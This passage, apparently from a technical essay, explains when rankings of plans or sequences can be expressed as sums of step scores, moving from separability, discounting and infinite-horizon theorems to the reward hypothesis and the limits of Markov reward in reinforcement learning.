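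One of their examples works equally well for plans. Suppose there are five optional steps, a to e, with values of 7, 10, 16, 20 and 22, and the judge ranks all 32 possible plans by their totals. {a, b} has a total of 17 and {d} has 20, so {d} is better. Now let the judge reverse this preference, and also reverse it whenever the same further steps join both plans. No other plan lies between the two in any of these cases, so the new ranking is still transitive and separable. But it contains these four preferences:

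| Better plan | Worse plan |
|---|---|
| {a, d} | {b, c} |
| {b, d} | {a, e} |
| {c, e} | {a, b, d} |
| {a, b} | {d} |

Each column contains a, b and d twice and c and e once. Any scores would therefore give the columns equal totals, so no scores can make all four plans on the left better than their counterparts on the right. If a plan could repeat steps, the judge could join each column into one long plan and notice the contradiction, but here a plan can use each step only once.

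Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg needed separate axioms to rule out such lists of preferences. *Probing the Quantitative-Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* (2023) describes the infinitely many they proposed, called the finite cancellation axioms, each of which forbids balanced lists of a certain length. A ranking that satisfies de Finetti's axioms comes from adding up numbers exactly when it also satisfies all of these. According to Edelman and colleagues, de Finetti's axioms already exclude balanced lists of two or three preferences, so any that remain have at least four.

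### Strict priority

A ranking can be consistent at every plan length even if no single set of scores reproduces it at all lengths. Suppose a judge always prefers the plan with more first-grade steps and uses second-grade steps only to break ties. Adding the same steps to two plans changes their counts equally, so the judge's ranking stays consistent however long the plans become. Arlegi and Dimitrov characterized a rule for sets that counts bad items first, which gives the same kind of strict priority to avoiding them.

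For plans with k steps, scores of 1, γ and 0 reproduce this ranking if γ is below 1/k, because k second-grade steps then total less than one first-grade step. For example, a γ of 0.01 works for plans of up to 99 steps, but with 100 steps, a plan of only second-grade steps ties with one that has a single first-grade step and 99 third-grade steps. No positive γ works for plans of every length, because 1/k shrinks toward zero as k grows. γ cannot be zero either, since second-grade and third-grade steps would then have the same score.

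Limiting the length of runs removes this difficulty. If an agent can take at most 100 steps, a developer can score helpful steps 1, neutral steps 0 and harmful steps −100. The total then always favors the run with fewer harmful steps and, among runs with equally many, the one with more helpful steps. Without a limit, enough helpful steps can outweigh a harmful one, however large its finite penalty. The developer can still apply the priority rule by counting harmful and helpful steps separately and comparing the harmful counts first.

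### Separability in sequences

The order of steps in a plan matters. For example, testing a program before releasing it is better than testing it afterwards. Kocik (2020), in *Induced orders in free monoids of words*, examined what a ranking of single items implies about sequences of different lengths. The work grew out of a model of verb tenses, but the method is general. One sequence is at least as good as another if neutral items can be inserted so that both have the same length and the first is at least as good at every position.

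Kocik proved that this method never ranks two different sequences each above the other, but it leaves many pairs unranked. If steps are only good or bad, deleting bad steps or inserting good ones improves a sequence. The method does not rank "good, then bad" against "bad, then good", for example, because that requires a further judgment about timing.

Much stronger conclusions follow if the quality of a step can vary without gaps. For any improvement in one step, there is then some worsening of another that exactly cancels it, at least for small changes. The classic theorem comes from Debreu's *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory*, a paper of 1960 that builds on a geometric result about three families of parallel lines in a plane. It assumes the following:

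- The ranking is complete, transitive and continuous, so that very small changes to two plans never reverse a strict preference between them.
- At least three steps affect the ranking.
- Every group of steps is separable from the others.

Each position in the plan must then have its own scoring function, and the plan with the higher total score ranks higher. The scores are cardinal, since they are unique up to a common unit and the addition of constants.

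A construction shows why separability leads to addition. Suppose a plan has three steps, and let the unit of measurement be a small improvement in step 3, from z₀ to z₁. Starting from level x₀ of step 1, let x₁ and x₂ be the levels for which the moves from x₀ to x₁ and from x₁ to x₂ are each exactly as good as the unit. Let y₀, y₁ and y₂ be the levels of step 2 found in the same way. The plan (x₁, y₁, z₀) is then one unit above (x₀, y₀, z₀) in both step 1 and step 2.

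1. The move from y₀ to y₁ is worth the same as the unit, so (x₁, y₁, z₀) is as good as (x₁, y₀, z₁).
2. The move from x₁ to x₂ is worth the same as the unit too, so (x₁, y₀, z₁) is as good as (x₂, y₀, z₀).

One unit in each of two steps is therefore worth as much as two units in one of them, which is what adding the scores would give. Each comparison keeps one step fixed, and separability guarantees that the level at which it is fixed doesn't affect the result. By choosing small enough units, the judge could measure every level as precisely as desired.

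The theorem needs three steps because the argument uses step 3 to compare the other two. With two steps, separability requires only that a better step makes a better plan. A rule that adds the two scores and then adds the lower one again meets that requirement, but no rescaling of the scores turns it into a sum. Extending the rule to three steps breaks separability. If the third step scores 0, then scores of (1, 6) on the first two steps beat (3, 3) by 7 to 6. If the third step scores 10, then (3, 3) wins by 19 to 18.

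W. M. Gorman showed in 1968 that if overlapping groups of steps are separable, the other groups are too. In a three-step plan, for example, it is enough to check that the first two steps are separable from the last and the last two from the first.

Gapless levels therefore serve the purpose that repetition served for multisets. With only a few grades, the exact matches that the construction requires may not exist, which is how the four-grade rankings and the ranking of 32 plans can be non-additive. Continuity also rules out strict priority, under which an arbitrarily small improvement in the most important respect would outweigh any loss in the others.

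### Stationarity and discounting

Debreu's theorem allows the same action to be worth 5 as the first step and 1 as the last, with no relation between the two values. Koopmans (1960) supplied such a relation in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*. He studied preferences over endless consumption programs and showed that, at least for broad classes of programs, simple postulates imply impatience, a preference for getting good things earlier.

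The main postulate is *stationarity*. If two programs have the same first period, removing it and moving everything else one period earlier does not change which program is better. In an example from HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization*, a person who prefers one apple today to two tomorrow must also prefer one apple in 30 days to two in 31 days.

Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, give a clean version of the theorem. Together with some technical conditions, stationarity and the separability of the first two periods imply that the better program is the one with the higher value of

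u(x₁) + ρu(x₂) + ρ²u(x₃) + …

Here u is a single scoring function for all periods and ρ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Separability need only be assumed for the first two periods because stationarity extends it to later ones.

The discount factor ρ comes from stationarity. If a sum scores period 1 with the function V₁, period 2 with V₂ and so on, then by stationarity V₂, V₃, V₄ and so on must rank programs that start in period 2 exactly as V₁, V₂, V₃ and so on rank the same programs when they start in period 1. Two sums that produce the same ranking can differ only by a common factor and added constants. So, constants aside, V₂ is ρ times V₁, V₃ is ρ times V₂, and so on. The factor must be below 1 because the total for an endless program of equally good periods would otherwise be infinite.

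Bleichrodt and colleagues wrote their paper to fill a gap in Koopmans's analysis. He never stated which programs the preferences cover, and his axioms imply that u has an upper and a lower limit. Without an upper limit, a program's quality could rise so fast that its total would be infinite despite the discounting. Their version restricts the ranking to programs with finite totals, using only conditions on preferences. The main condition is that the sufficiently distant future hardly affects any comparison.

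They also call stationarity the most critical condition when researchers test the model on people. Observed violations led economists to develop alternatives such as hyperbolic discounting, in which impatience declines with delay. Stationarity is also questionable for an agent with a deadline. It may be better to write tests before a new feature when many steps are left, but to write the feature when three are left.

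Step values can be added up even when the discount factor is not constant. Webb (2026), in *Separating Discounting from Changing Utility*, compares the discount rates that the United States and the United Kingdom use to evaluate public projects. The United States suggests a constant 2% a year, while the United Kingdom uses 3.5% for delays of up to 30 years, 3% for delays of 31 to 75 years and 2.5% beyond that. Both governments weight future benefits by a fixed schedule and add them up, even though the officials who decide what counts as a benefit change over time.

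Webb identifies the principle behind such schedules by comparing the weights of different periods. In each comparison, the decision maker finds two programs equally good, and both contain the same mediocre outcome but in different periods. That outcome is then replaced with a better one in both programs, and the period improved in the program now preferred has more weight. A fixed schedule is justified if these comparisons of periods come out the same at every decision date, provided that the delays are the same and the outcomes reflect current tastes. A constant rate also requires that the decision maker's verdict on two calendar periods stay the same as those periods draw nearer. The American schedule satisfies this further condition, but the British one doesn't. A developer can similarly keep the scoring of steps separate from the weighting of early and late steps.

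### Adding up moments

Koopmans started from preferences between whole programs, whereas Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, started from judgments of single moments, which is closer to scoring steps. They call the pleasure or pain of a moment its *instant utility*. A person can report it as it happens, for example by moving a slider. An episode's *profile* is the course of instant utility over the episode, and two profiles can be joined end to end. The theory concerns how good the whole episode was for the person.

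The instant ratings need only be ordinal, with one addition: they must identify a neutral level, which is neither good nor bad. Three axioms then connect moments to episodes:

1. Adding a neutral stretch to an episode does not change its total utility.
2. Raising the instant utility of some moments does not lower the total utility.
3. Replacing one part of an episode with a part that has a higher total utility raises the total utility of the whole.

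The third axiom is separability for stretches of time. Theorem 1 shows that a continuous ranking satisfies all three axioms exactly when there is a nondecreasing function v, with v(0) = 0, such that the better episode has the larger integral of v(instant utility) over time. This means that v converts each moment's rating into a value, and an episode's total is the sum of these values, each weighted by how long it lasts.

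The proof resembles the earlier ones. Kahneman and colleagues extend all profiles to the same length with neutral time, which changes nothing under the first axiom, and cut them into three or more equal intervals. The third axiom makes the beginning and the end of a profile separable from the rest. By Gorman's result, every group of intervals is then separable, so each interval has its own scoring function and the scores add up. Under the first axiom, an hour at a given level is equally good before or after neutral hours, so all intervals must have the same scoring function. Cutting the time into ever smaller intervals extends the result from sums to integrals.

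The theorem does not determine v, so the moment ratings alone don't rank all episodes. Suppose one episode has a minute rated 9 and a minute rated 1, and another has two minutes rated 4. If v leaves the ratings as they are, the first episode ranks higher, by 10 to 8. If v takes square roots, they tie at 4. If v takes cube roots, the second ranks higher, by 3.17 to 3.08. All three functions preserve the order of the ratings and the neutral point. To find the right one, somebody has to compare episodes. If one minute at 9 is exactly as good as three minutes at 4, then v(9) is three times v(4). Duration is used here to measure v, as the number of steps was for multisets.

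The conversion is unnecessary if the ratings are cardinal. In Theorem 2, Kahneman and colleagues add a condition to the first two axioms: raising the ratings in two episodes by the same amount, for the same length of time, never changes which episode is better. They show that total utility is then the integral of the ratings themselves.

Theorem 1 implies that the order of moments does not matter. Total utility depends only on how long the person spends at each level, so an episode that gets steadily better is as good as the same episode in reverse. The theorem also implies that adding an unpleasant stretch can't improve an episode. The three researchers report experiments in which people broke this rule.

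The first axiom separates this result from Koopmans's theorem. Under discounting, a neutral first hour delays everything after it and so gives those later hours less weight. A developer who discounts step scores therefore accepts that a neutral step makes a successful run worse. That may be desirable when delay is harmful, but it is a decision about the plan, and no score for the neutral step alone can represent it.

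### The afternoon walk

Kahneman and colleagues argue that separability is reasonable for instant utilities, provided that instant utility incorporates all effects of order and all interactions between activities. They acknowledge that activities themselves are not separable. For example, whether a strenuous walk is a better way to spend the afternoon than reading a book depends on the morning. The book may be better after a morning of tennis, and the walk may be better after a morning at the computer. They mention economic models that respond by giving up addition, but reply that the theorem concerns instant utilities, not activities. A tired person enjoys the walk less, and the rating of the walk will reflect that.

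Their reply is convincing for pleasure and pain. A person can report how pleasant the walk is at three o'clock without knowing or calculating how good the whole day will be. The ratings exist before anyone ranks the days, so the axioms are claims that someone could reject. For example, they imply that 20 minutes at a high level followed by 20 at a low one are as good as the reverse. Someone who thinks a day should end well, apart from how its moments feel, disagrees with the theory even if they accept every rating.

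The reply proves too much if the ratings may depend on anything at all. For any formula that gives each plan a number, however strange, we could rate every step except the last as neutral and give the last step the plan's number. The ratings would add up to the right total for every plan, but only because we had already ranked the plans. The progress scores of Xi and colleagues, which measure changes in the chance of success, also add up by construction, so their adding up is no evidence that the steps are separable.

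Step judgments also save less labor when a step's value depends on context. Suppose an agent has ten possible actions and plans have five steps. If an action's value never depends on context, ten ratings are enough to rank all 100,000 plans. If it can depend on everything the agent did before, the judge has to rate every action after every possible history. That takes 111,110 ratings, more than rating each plan directly. A compromise is to let the rating depend only on the previous action, which takes 110 ratings but causes errors where earlier actions matter.

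A rating made on the spot can also reflect only what has happened so far. Fatigue from the morning lowers the pleasure of the walk, but nothing that happens in the evening can change how the walk felt. This doesn't matter for a theory of pleasure, because a bad evening gets bad ratings of its own. But an agent's step, such as logging in to a site, is often valuable because of what it makes possible later. To rate such a step, the judge has to wait for the rest of the run or predict it.

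The reply therefore defends the theorem only where people can rate moments without consulting the value of the whole, and elsewhere it leaves the theorem without content. For step scores, the theorem has content only if something limits in advance what a score may take into account. Reinforcement learning usually sets such a limit by letting the reward depend only on the current state and action.

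### Endless sequences

For plans of a fixed finite length, the plain sum of step values treats all times equally and counts every improvement. These two aims conflict for endless sequences, which arise in tasks with no natural last step, such as monitoring a server.

The long-run average treats all times equally, but it gives the sequence 2, 3, 3, 3, … the same value as 3, 3, 3, 3, …, so it ignores an improvement in the first period. The plain sum is infinite for both. Discounting counts the improvement but gives later periods less weight. HET Website describes the choice in terms of generations: some must count for less than others if each is to count at all, because no single generation counts when all count equally.

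Economists state the two aims as axioms. *Strong Pareto* requires that a sequence becomes better if at least one period improves and none gets worse. *Anonymity* requires that swapping the values of two periods leaves the sequence equally good. Extending anonymity to every rearrangement of infinitely many periods would contradict strong Pareto. For example, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, … are rearrangements of each other, since both contain infinitely many ones and infinitely many zeros, but the second is better by strong Pareto.

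Peter Diamond showed in 1965 that no complete, transitive and continuous ranking satisfies both axioms, even if anonymity covers only finitely many exchanges. Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that, even without continuity, no function that assigns a number to each sequence satisfies both. Their proof needs only two possible values per period. Suppose there were such a function W for sequences of zeros and ones.

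1. List all the fractions between 0 and 1 in some order. For each real number r between 0 and 1, let x(r) be the sequence that has a 1 in every position where the listed fraction is below r, and a 0 elsewhere.
2. Let y(r) be the same sequence with its first 0 changed to 1. By strong Pareto, W gives y(r) a higher number than x(r), so there is a gap between the two numbers.
3. Take a larger number s. The sequence x(s) has infinitely many ones that x(r) lacks, while y(r) has only one. If x(s) has a 0 in that position, exchange two values in y(r) so that its additional 1 falls where x(s) has a 1 too. By anonymity, this does not change the value of y(r). By strong Pareto, x(s) is better than y(r). The gap for s therefore lies entirely above the gap for r.
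4. Every gap contains a fraction, and the gaps don't overlap, so each real number between 0 and 1 would have a fraction of its own. That is impossible, because there are more real numbers than fractions.

Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that a complete and transitive ranking without numbers can satisfy both axioms. Mabrouk (2018), in *On the Extension and Decomposition of a Preorder under Translation Invariance*, proves a related result that shows how such proofs work. The proof begins with an explicit but incomplete rule, the fixed-step catching-up criterion. Under this rule, one sequence is at least as good as another if, when their running totals are compared at some fixed interval, such as every ten periods, its total is at least as high at every check from some point on. This makes 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 0, 1, 0, 1, … equally good, since their running totals agree after every second period.

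The criterion cannot rank two sequences that keep overtaking each other for longer and longer stretches. Mabrouk shows that one can always rank another such pair without changing the existing comparisons or violating *translation invariance*, the condition that adding the same sequence to both sides changes nothing. To get a complete ranking, the proof then uses the axiom of choice, which allows infinitely many arbitrary choices without a rule for making them. The resulting ranking satisfies strong Pareto and a version of anonymity that also allows some infinite rearrangements, but one cannot tell from the proof how the ranking orders any particular pair that the criterion left open.

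William Zame in 2007 and Luc Lauwers in 2010 showed that better proofs cannot remove this limitation. Any complete ranking that satisfies strong Pareto and anonymity yields sets that mathematicians cannot construct without some form of the axiom of choice. Nobody can therefore write down an explicit rule that meets both conditions and ranks every pair of infinite sequences. The catching-up criterion is explicit, but it leaves some pairs unranked.

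## Theorems on which plan rankings step rewards can express

Standard reinforcement learning uses a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the current state and action. The *return* of a run is the sum of its rewards, usually discounted by a factor γ at each step. In 2004 Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, that every goal amounts to maximizing the expected value of such a sum. If it held without restriction, a developer could find step rewards to match any ranking of plans. Several theorems test this by determining whether suitable step rewards exist for a given ranking of whole runs or policies.

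### A task that no Markov reward expresses

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and can convey it to a learning agent, Bob, only through a reward function. Alice's task can take three forms:

- a set of acceptable policies;
- an order on policies, which may leave some pairs unranked;
- an order on trajectories of a fixed length.

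A reward expresses the task if the expected returns from the starting state match Alice's verdicts. Abel and colleagues proved that each of the three forms includes tasks that no Markov reward can express in some environments.

A single example covers all three. Their version uses abstract states and actions, but a backup schedule has the same structure. Suppose an agent backs up a database at noon and at midnight, each time to drive A or drive B, and the developer wants the two copies on different drives. The state is the time of day. There are four policies, AA, AB, BA and BB, where the first letter is the noon drive. The agent alternates between the two states whatever it does, so a policy's return is a noon part, which depends only on the noon drive, plus a midnight part, which depends only on the midnight drive. Therefore

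V(AA) + V(BB) = V(AB) + V(BA),

because each side contains both noon parts and both midnight parts once. If AB and BA share the highest return v, the right side is 2v. Neither AA nor BB can exceed v, so both must equal v, and all four policies are optimal. It doesn't help to let AB and BA have different returns. If both beat AA and BB, the right side would be larger than the left.

The developer's preference is not separable, because drive B is the better choice at midnight if the noon choice was drive A, but the worse choice if it was drive B. Abel and colleagues give another example, in which an agent on a grid may move in any direction but should always keep to the same one. If the state records only the agent's position, no Markov reward ranks the four acceptable policies above all others.

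Step rewards can express some tasks only in a looser sense. Suppose drive B is unreliable and the developer objects only to BB. A reward of 1 for drive A and 0 for drive B gives the other three policies higher returns than BB. But because of the same equation, no reward gives those three equal returns and BB a lower one.

The result also depends on requiring the reward to do more than single out one policy. In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) point out that if the task is to follow one particular policy, it is enough to give a reward of +1 for the action that policy prescribes and −1 for any other. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, argue that this test is too weak because training rarely finds the best policy in complex environments, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies that training may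 produce.

### Finding the reward, or proving that there is none

Abel and colleagues also gave a fast procedure that finds a suitable reward whenever one exists. For each policy, it computes how often the agent can expect to take each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. The policy's return is the sum of these visit counts, each multiplied by the matching reward. Each requirement, such as "AB must beat AA", is therefore a linear inequality with the rewards as unknowns. A linear program, a standard optimization method, searches for rewards that satisfy all the inequalities by the largest possible margin ε. If no positive margin is possible, no reward expresses the task. In the backup example, AB must beat AA and BA must beat BB, each by at least ε. Adding the two inequalities and canceling the equal totals leaves 0 ≥ 2ε, so no positive margin is possible.

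Comparing every policy would take too long, since ten states with three actions each allow 59,049 policies. For a set of acceptable policies, the procedure therefore compares only the acceptable ones and their unacceptable neighbors, which differ from an acceptable policy in a single state. This is enough because changing the action in one state at a time can turn any policy into an optimal one without ever lowering its return. A path of such changes that starts from an unacceptable policy must pass through one of these neighbors. If every acceptable policy has a higher return than every neighbor, it also has a higher return than the starting policy.

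The procedure is fast only if a reward can be any number. When Alice may use only finitely many values, such as 0 and 1, the problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. This limits developers who label steps only with values such as +1, 0 and −1. Abel and colleagues proved that a task can be expressible in each of several environments separately even though no single reward expresses it in all of them.

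One experiment tested how common inexpressible tasks are by running the procedure on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, using 200 sets for each setting. In nearly all settings, some sets were inexpressible. The share of expressible sets fell as the acceptable policies became more different from one another. More sets were expressible when the acceptable policies only had to beat the rest than when they also had to tie with one another. Inexpressible tasks are therefore not limited to contrived examples, but the experiment doesn't show how often developers will run into them, because the tasks people care about are not random sets of policies.

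They also tested the procedure's reward on a small grid with a goal and a fire, where the agent slipped sideways 35% of the time. Two very cautious policies counted as acceptable. The agent quickly learned one of them with the designed reward. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, its policy stayed slightly different from both.

Abel and Ho later overstated the main theorem, writing as if every finite environment had a set of acceptable policies that no reward can express. In an environment with only one state, a policy is a single action, so a reward of 1 for acceptable actions and 0 for the others expresses any set.

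### From lotteries to rewards

Debreu's theorem, which derives sums from separability, assumes that steps can occur in any combination. As Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note, trajectories don't meet this assumption. For example, an agent that has not logged in can't submit a comment. The theorems on rewards rely on lotteries instead, such as a 30% chance of one run and a 70% chance of another. They build on four axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern made famous in the 1940s. The ranking of lotteries must be complete and transitive, and it must satisfy two further conditions:

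- *Independence*: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- *Continuity*: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

A ranking satisfies all four conditions exactly when each run can be given a utility so that the higher-ranked lottery always has the higher expected utility. These utilities are for whole runs and don't yet give values for single steps.

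Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a ranking can satisfy these axioms and still fit no fixed discount factor. In the paper's example, an agent walks along a cliff forever on one of three parallel paths. It can jump down to a lower path but can't climb back up. Pitis assigned values to staying on each path and to several routes with jumps. With γ at 0.9, rewards that fit the other routes imply values of −30 and −20 for staying on two of the paths, instead of the 100 and 0 that Pitis assigned. This reverses the order of the two paths, and no other fixed factor below 1 fits all the assigned values.

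Pitis therefore added three axioms. The most important, *dynamic consistency*, requires the agent to rank plans for what to do after an action the same way just before taking the action as just after. It plays a role similar to Koopmans's stationarity. The value of an action followed by a policy is then a reward plus a factor times the expected value of what follows. Both the reward and the factor can depend on the state and action. The factor can exceed 1 for some steps, as long as the distant future eventually stops mattering.

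If a ranking of this kind has a best policy, that policy is also best under some reward with a fixed discount factor. But this reward can reverse the order of worse policies, which matters if training never reaches the best one.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh reached a similar formula with a single extra axiom, *memorylessness*: the ranking of possible futures from a state does not depend on how the agent got there. Each step then has a reward and a positive multiplier that applies to everything after it. For example, an agent might fix a bug with a quick patch (reward 3, multiplier 0.5) or a thorough repair (reward 1, multiplier 1), both of which lead to the same state. If the run ends there, the patch ranks higher, with a total of 3 against 1. If a feature worth 10 follows, the repair ranks higher, with 11 against 8. Under memorylessness, the ranking of two steps can therefore depend on what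 follows them, even though it cannot depend on what came before.

Strengthening the axiom to *additivity* makes every multiplier 1, so a run's value is a plain sum of its step rewards. An even stronger axiom covers goals for which only the result matters, as in chess but not in figure skating. Under that axiom, a run's value is the score of its last state minus the score of its first. Developers use the same form in potential-based reward shaping.

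### The five axioms behind the reward hypothesis

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) combine these results into an exact condition. They treat a goal as a ranking of lotteries over *histories*, which are finite sequences of observations and actions. One policy is better than another if its lottery over histories ranks higher at every length from some point onward. This definition covers both tasks that end and tasks that go on forever.

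Their fifth axiom is *temporal γ-indifference*. Let t be a step, and let t·A mean taking t and then continuing with A. The axiom gives each step a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1 and requires that the following two lotteries be equally good for every A and B:

- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise B;
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise A.

Suppose A is worth 10, B is worth 4, and t is worth 2 and has a factor of 0.5. Then t·A is worth 2 + 5 = 7, and t·B is worth 2 + 2 = 4. The probabilities are two thirds and one third, so the first lottery is worth (2/3) × 7 + (1/3) × 4 = 6, and the second is worth (2/3) × 4 + (1/3) × 10 = 6. Taking t first halves the gap between A and B, from 6 to 3, and the axiom requires t to shrink every such gap by the same factor. With a factor of 1, both lotteries are coin flips, and the judge must not mind which history t delays.

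Bowling and colleagues proved that a ranking satisfies all five axioms exactly when there is a reward r(t) for each step such that the better lottery has the higher expected utility, the empty history has utility 0, and

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

for every step t and history h. The formula follows quickly from the axioms. Let A be the history h, let B be the empty history, and define r(t) as the utility of t alone. Setting the two lotteries' expected utilities equal and multiplying by 1 + γ(t) gives the formula. The researchers have also published a version of the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

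The empty history sets the zero point of the reward scale, which comparisons between steps leave undetermined. Multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number preserves the ranking, but adding a constant to them would change it. If γ(t) is 1, putting a step in front of a history improves the history exactly when the step's reward is positive.

The theorem includes the earlier results. Temporal γ-indifference is equivalent to memorylessness if γ(t) can be any positive number, and to additivity if γ(t) must be 1.

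Bowling and colleagues also describe how to compute the rewards from a judge's preferences. The judge ranks all the steps, each done once and each done twice in a row. For every option between the best and the worst, the judge then finds a mixture of those two that is exactly as good. If a step is worth 2 when done once and 3 when done twice, its factor is 3/2 − 1 = 0.5. The number of judgments therefore grows with the number of different steps, not with the number of possible runs. But a ranking of single steps is not enough, because the method also needs some judgments of two steps in a row and the cardinal information that the mixtures provide.

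The reward hypothesis is thus true of exactly those goals that satisfy the five axioms. One objection is that people's choices often violate the first four. Bowling and colleagues reply that stating a goal is different from behaving rationally in pursuit of it. That is a fair defense of the hypothesis, but it is little help to developers who infer goals from people's choices between runs, since those choices may contain the same violations.

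### Goals that break an axiom

Developers often have several objectives at once, such as making an autonomous taxi safe, punctual and economical. Skalse and Abate proved that if a single Markov reward reproduces a ranking of policies based on several expected returns, then a weighted sum of the separate rewards does too. A single Markov reward therefore cannot express most other ways of combining objectives, including giving one strict priority over another, judging a policy by its worst objective, and counting how many objectives reach a threshold. The theorem is a counterpart of John Harsanyi's 1955 result on combining the preferences of several people.

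Which axiom fails depends on the goal. Bowling and colleagues show that a limit on an expected total breaks independence. Suppose the taxi should earn as much as possible while keeping its expected safety margin at zero or above, and consider three plans:

| Plan | Earnings | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 |
| B | 5 | −2 |
| C | 0 | 4 |

A is better than B because B violates the limit. Mixing each equally with C reverses their order. The mixture with A earns 1 with a margin of 2, and the mixture with B earns 2.5 with a margin of 1. Both respect the limit, so the mixture with B is better. Such limits can also break continuity. If one plan only just meets the limit, adding any amount of a plan that violates it makes the mixture violate it too, so there may be no mixture of the two that is exactly as good as a plan ranked between them.

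Strict priority violates only one of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, continuity. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) proves that a ranking satisfies the other three axioms and memorylessness exactly when it can be expressed by giving each step a list of rewards, compared in order of priority, with matrices as the multipliers. This result extends the case of a judge who counts first-grade steps, and uses second-grade steps only to break ties, to uncertain runs.

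Several rewards with thresholds can also handle the backup task. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) gives a solution for Abel and colleagues' abstract version. Applied to the drives, it gives each use of drive B a reward of 1 on one scale and −1 on another, and each use of drive A a reward of 0 on both. An acceptable policy needs a total of at least 2 on the first scale and at least −8 on the second. With a discount factor of 0.9, the totals on the first scale are 0 for AA, about 4.7 for AB, about 5.3 for BA and 10 for BB, and the totals on the second scale are the negatives of these. AA fails the first threshold, BB fails the second, and AB and BA meet both. Miura proved that suitable rewards and thresholds exist for any set of deterministic policies, provided that no acceptable policy produces the same visit counts as an unacceptable one. However, they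 may need as many scales as there are unacceptable policies.

Risk aversion causes a different problem. Skalse and Abate mention a developer who prefers a policy that reliably earns 5 to one that has an even chance of earning 11 or nothing. Economists often explain such choices by a utility function that rises ever more slowly, such as the square root of total earnings. The sure 5 then has a utility of 2.24, and the gamble has an expected utility of 1.66. But if the agent has already earned 100, the sure option has a utility of 10.25 and the gamble has an expected utility of 10.27, so the preference reverses. The four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms still hold because the developer maximizes expected utility, but temporal γ-indifference fails because the best choice depends on past earnings.

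One risk-averse function is an exception if the total is undiscounted and no step has a negative reward. With a utility of 1 − e^(−x) for a total of x, earning x first and y later has a utility of

(1 − e^(−x)) + e^(−x)(1 − e^(−y)).

This has the form Bowling and colleagues require, with 1 − e^(−x) as the reward and e^(−x) as the discount factor. Skalse and Abate list this type of function among those a Markov reward cannot express, but they assume a fixed discount factor.

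Bowling and colleagues discuss an agent that is penalized for variance in its return and attribute the difficulty to temporal γ-indifference. A variance penalty also violates the independence axiom. If a lottery's value is its mean minus its variance, a sure 0 and an even chance of 0 or 2 are both worth 0. Mixing each equally with a sure 2 turns the sure 0 into the even chance, still worth 0, and the even chance into a three-quarters chance of 2 and a one-quarter chance of 0, worth 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75. Independence requires the two mixtures to be equally good, so no expected sum of rewards can reproduce the whole ranking.

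Skalse and Abate's last class contains *modal* goals, which concern what the agent could have done, such as "you should always be able to return to the start". They prove that Markov rewards typically cannot express these goals either. These goals violate the earlier assumption that a goal ranks histories, not any of the five axioms. The same history can be acceptable in a building with open doors and unacceptable in one where a door has locked behind the agent. In a single known environment, the developer could work out which states allow a return and penalize the others. A reward that has to work in many environments can include that information only if the state does.

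### Letting the reward remember

If a ranking satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, there is always a way to reward steps, provided that the reward may depend on the history. Bowling and colleagues define the reward for taking step t after history h as

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h).

This is how much the step raises the utility of the run so far. Like progress scores, these rewards add up to the value of the whole run. In the backup example, if a pair of copies on different drives is worth 1 and everything else is worth 0, then using drive B at midnight earns 1 after drive A and 0 after drive B.

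Whether this helps depends on the axiom that the goal breaks:

| Goal | What fails | Does remembering the past help? |
|---|---|---|
| Copies on different drives | Temporal γ-indifference | Yes, if the agent remembers the last drive |
| Square root of total earnings | Temporal γ-indifference | Yes, if it remembers the total |
| Mean minus variance | Independence | Not for the full ranking |
| Limit on an expected total | Independence and continuity | No |
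| Strict priority | Continuity | No, but a list of rewards works |
| "Must be able to return" | The goal does not rank histories | Only if the record shows what the environment allows |

A reward that depends on the entire history is hard to compute and hard to learn from. Bowling and colleagues warn that computing it may be impossible for any agent or observer with limited memory. Abel and colleagues add that the number of possible histories grows so quickly with their length that such rewards may not be a reasonable target for learning. An agent learns the value of an action by trying it repeatedly in the same state, but when the state includes the whole history, the agent almost never meets the same state twice and has to generalize from similar histories.

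A short summary of the past is often enough to determine the reward. A *reward machine* has a finite number of internal states. It changes state as the agent acts and gives rewards that depend on those changes. For the backup task, its state needs to record only which drive has the latest copy. The agent needs this information too, or it can't tell which drive will earn the reward. Adding the machine's internal state to the agent's state makes the reward Markov again.

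Pitis's rule for how much to remember is that two histories can share a summary if they end in the same state and lead to the same ranking of everything the agent might do next. This works well for the backup drives, but the number of summaries can be infinite even when the environment has finitely many states. With the square-root utility, for example, different past totals can lead to different choices, so a finite-state machine is not enough if totals can grow without limit.

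*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares 17 ways of stating a goal. One is temporal logic, in which a formula such as "eventually reach the office and never enter the lab" is true or false of a whole run. Reward machines, temporal logic and long-run average rewards can each express tasks that the other two cannot. Subramani, Williams and colleagues found no method that was both among the most expressive and easy to optimize with current techniques. They also note that many systems that learn rewards from human feedback score one transition at a time, and so assume without testing that the reward is Markov.

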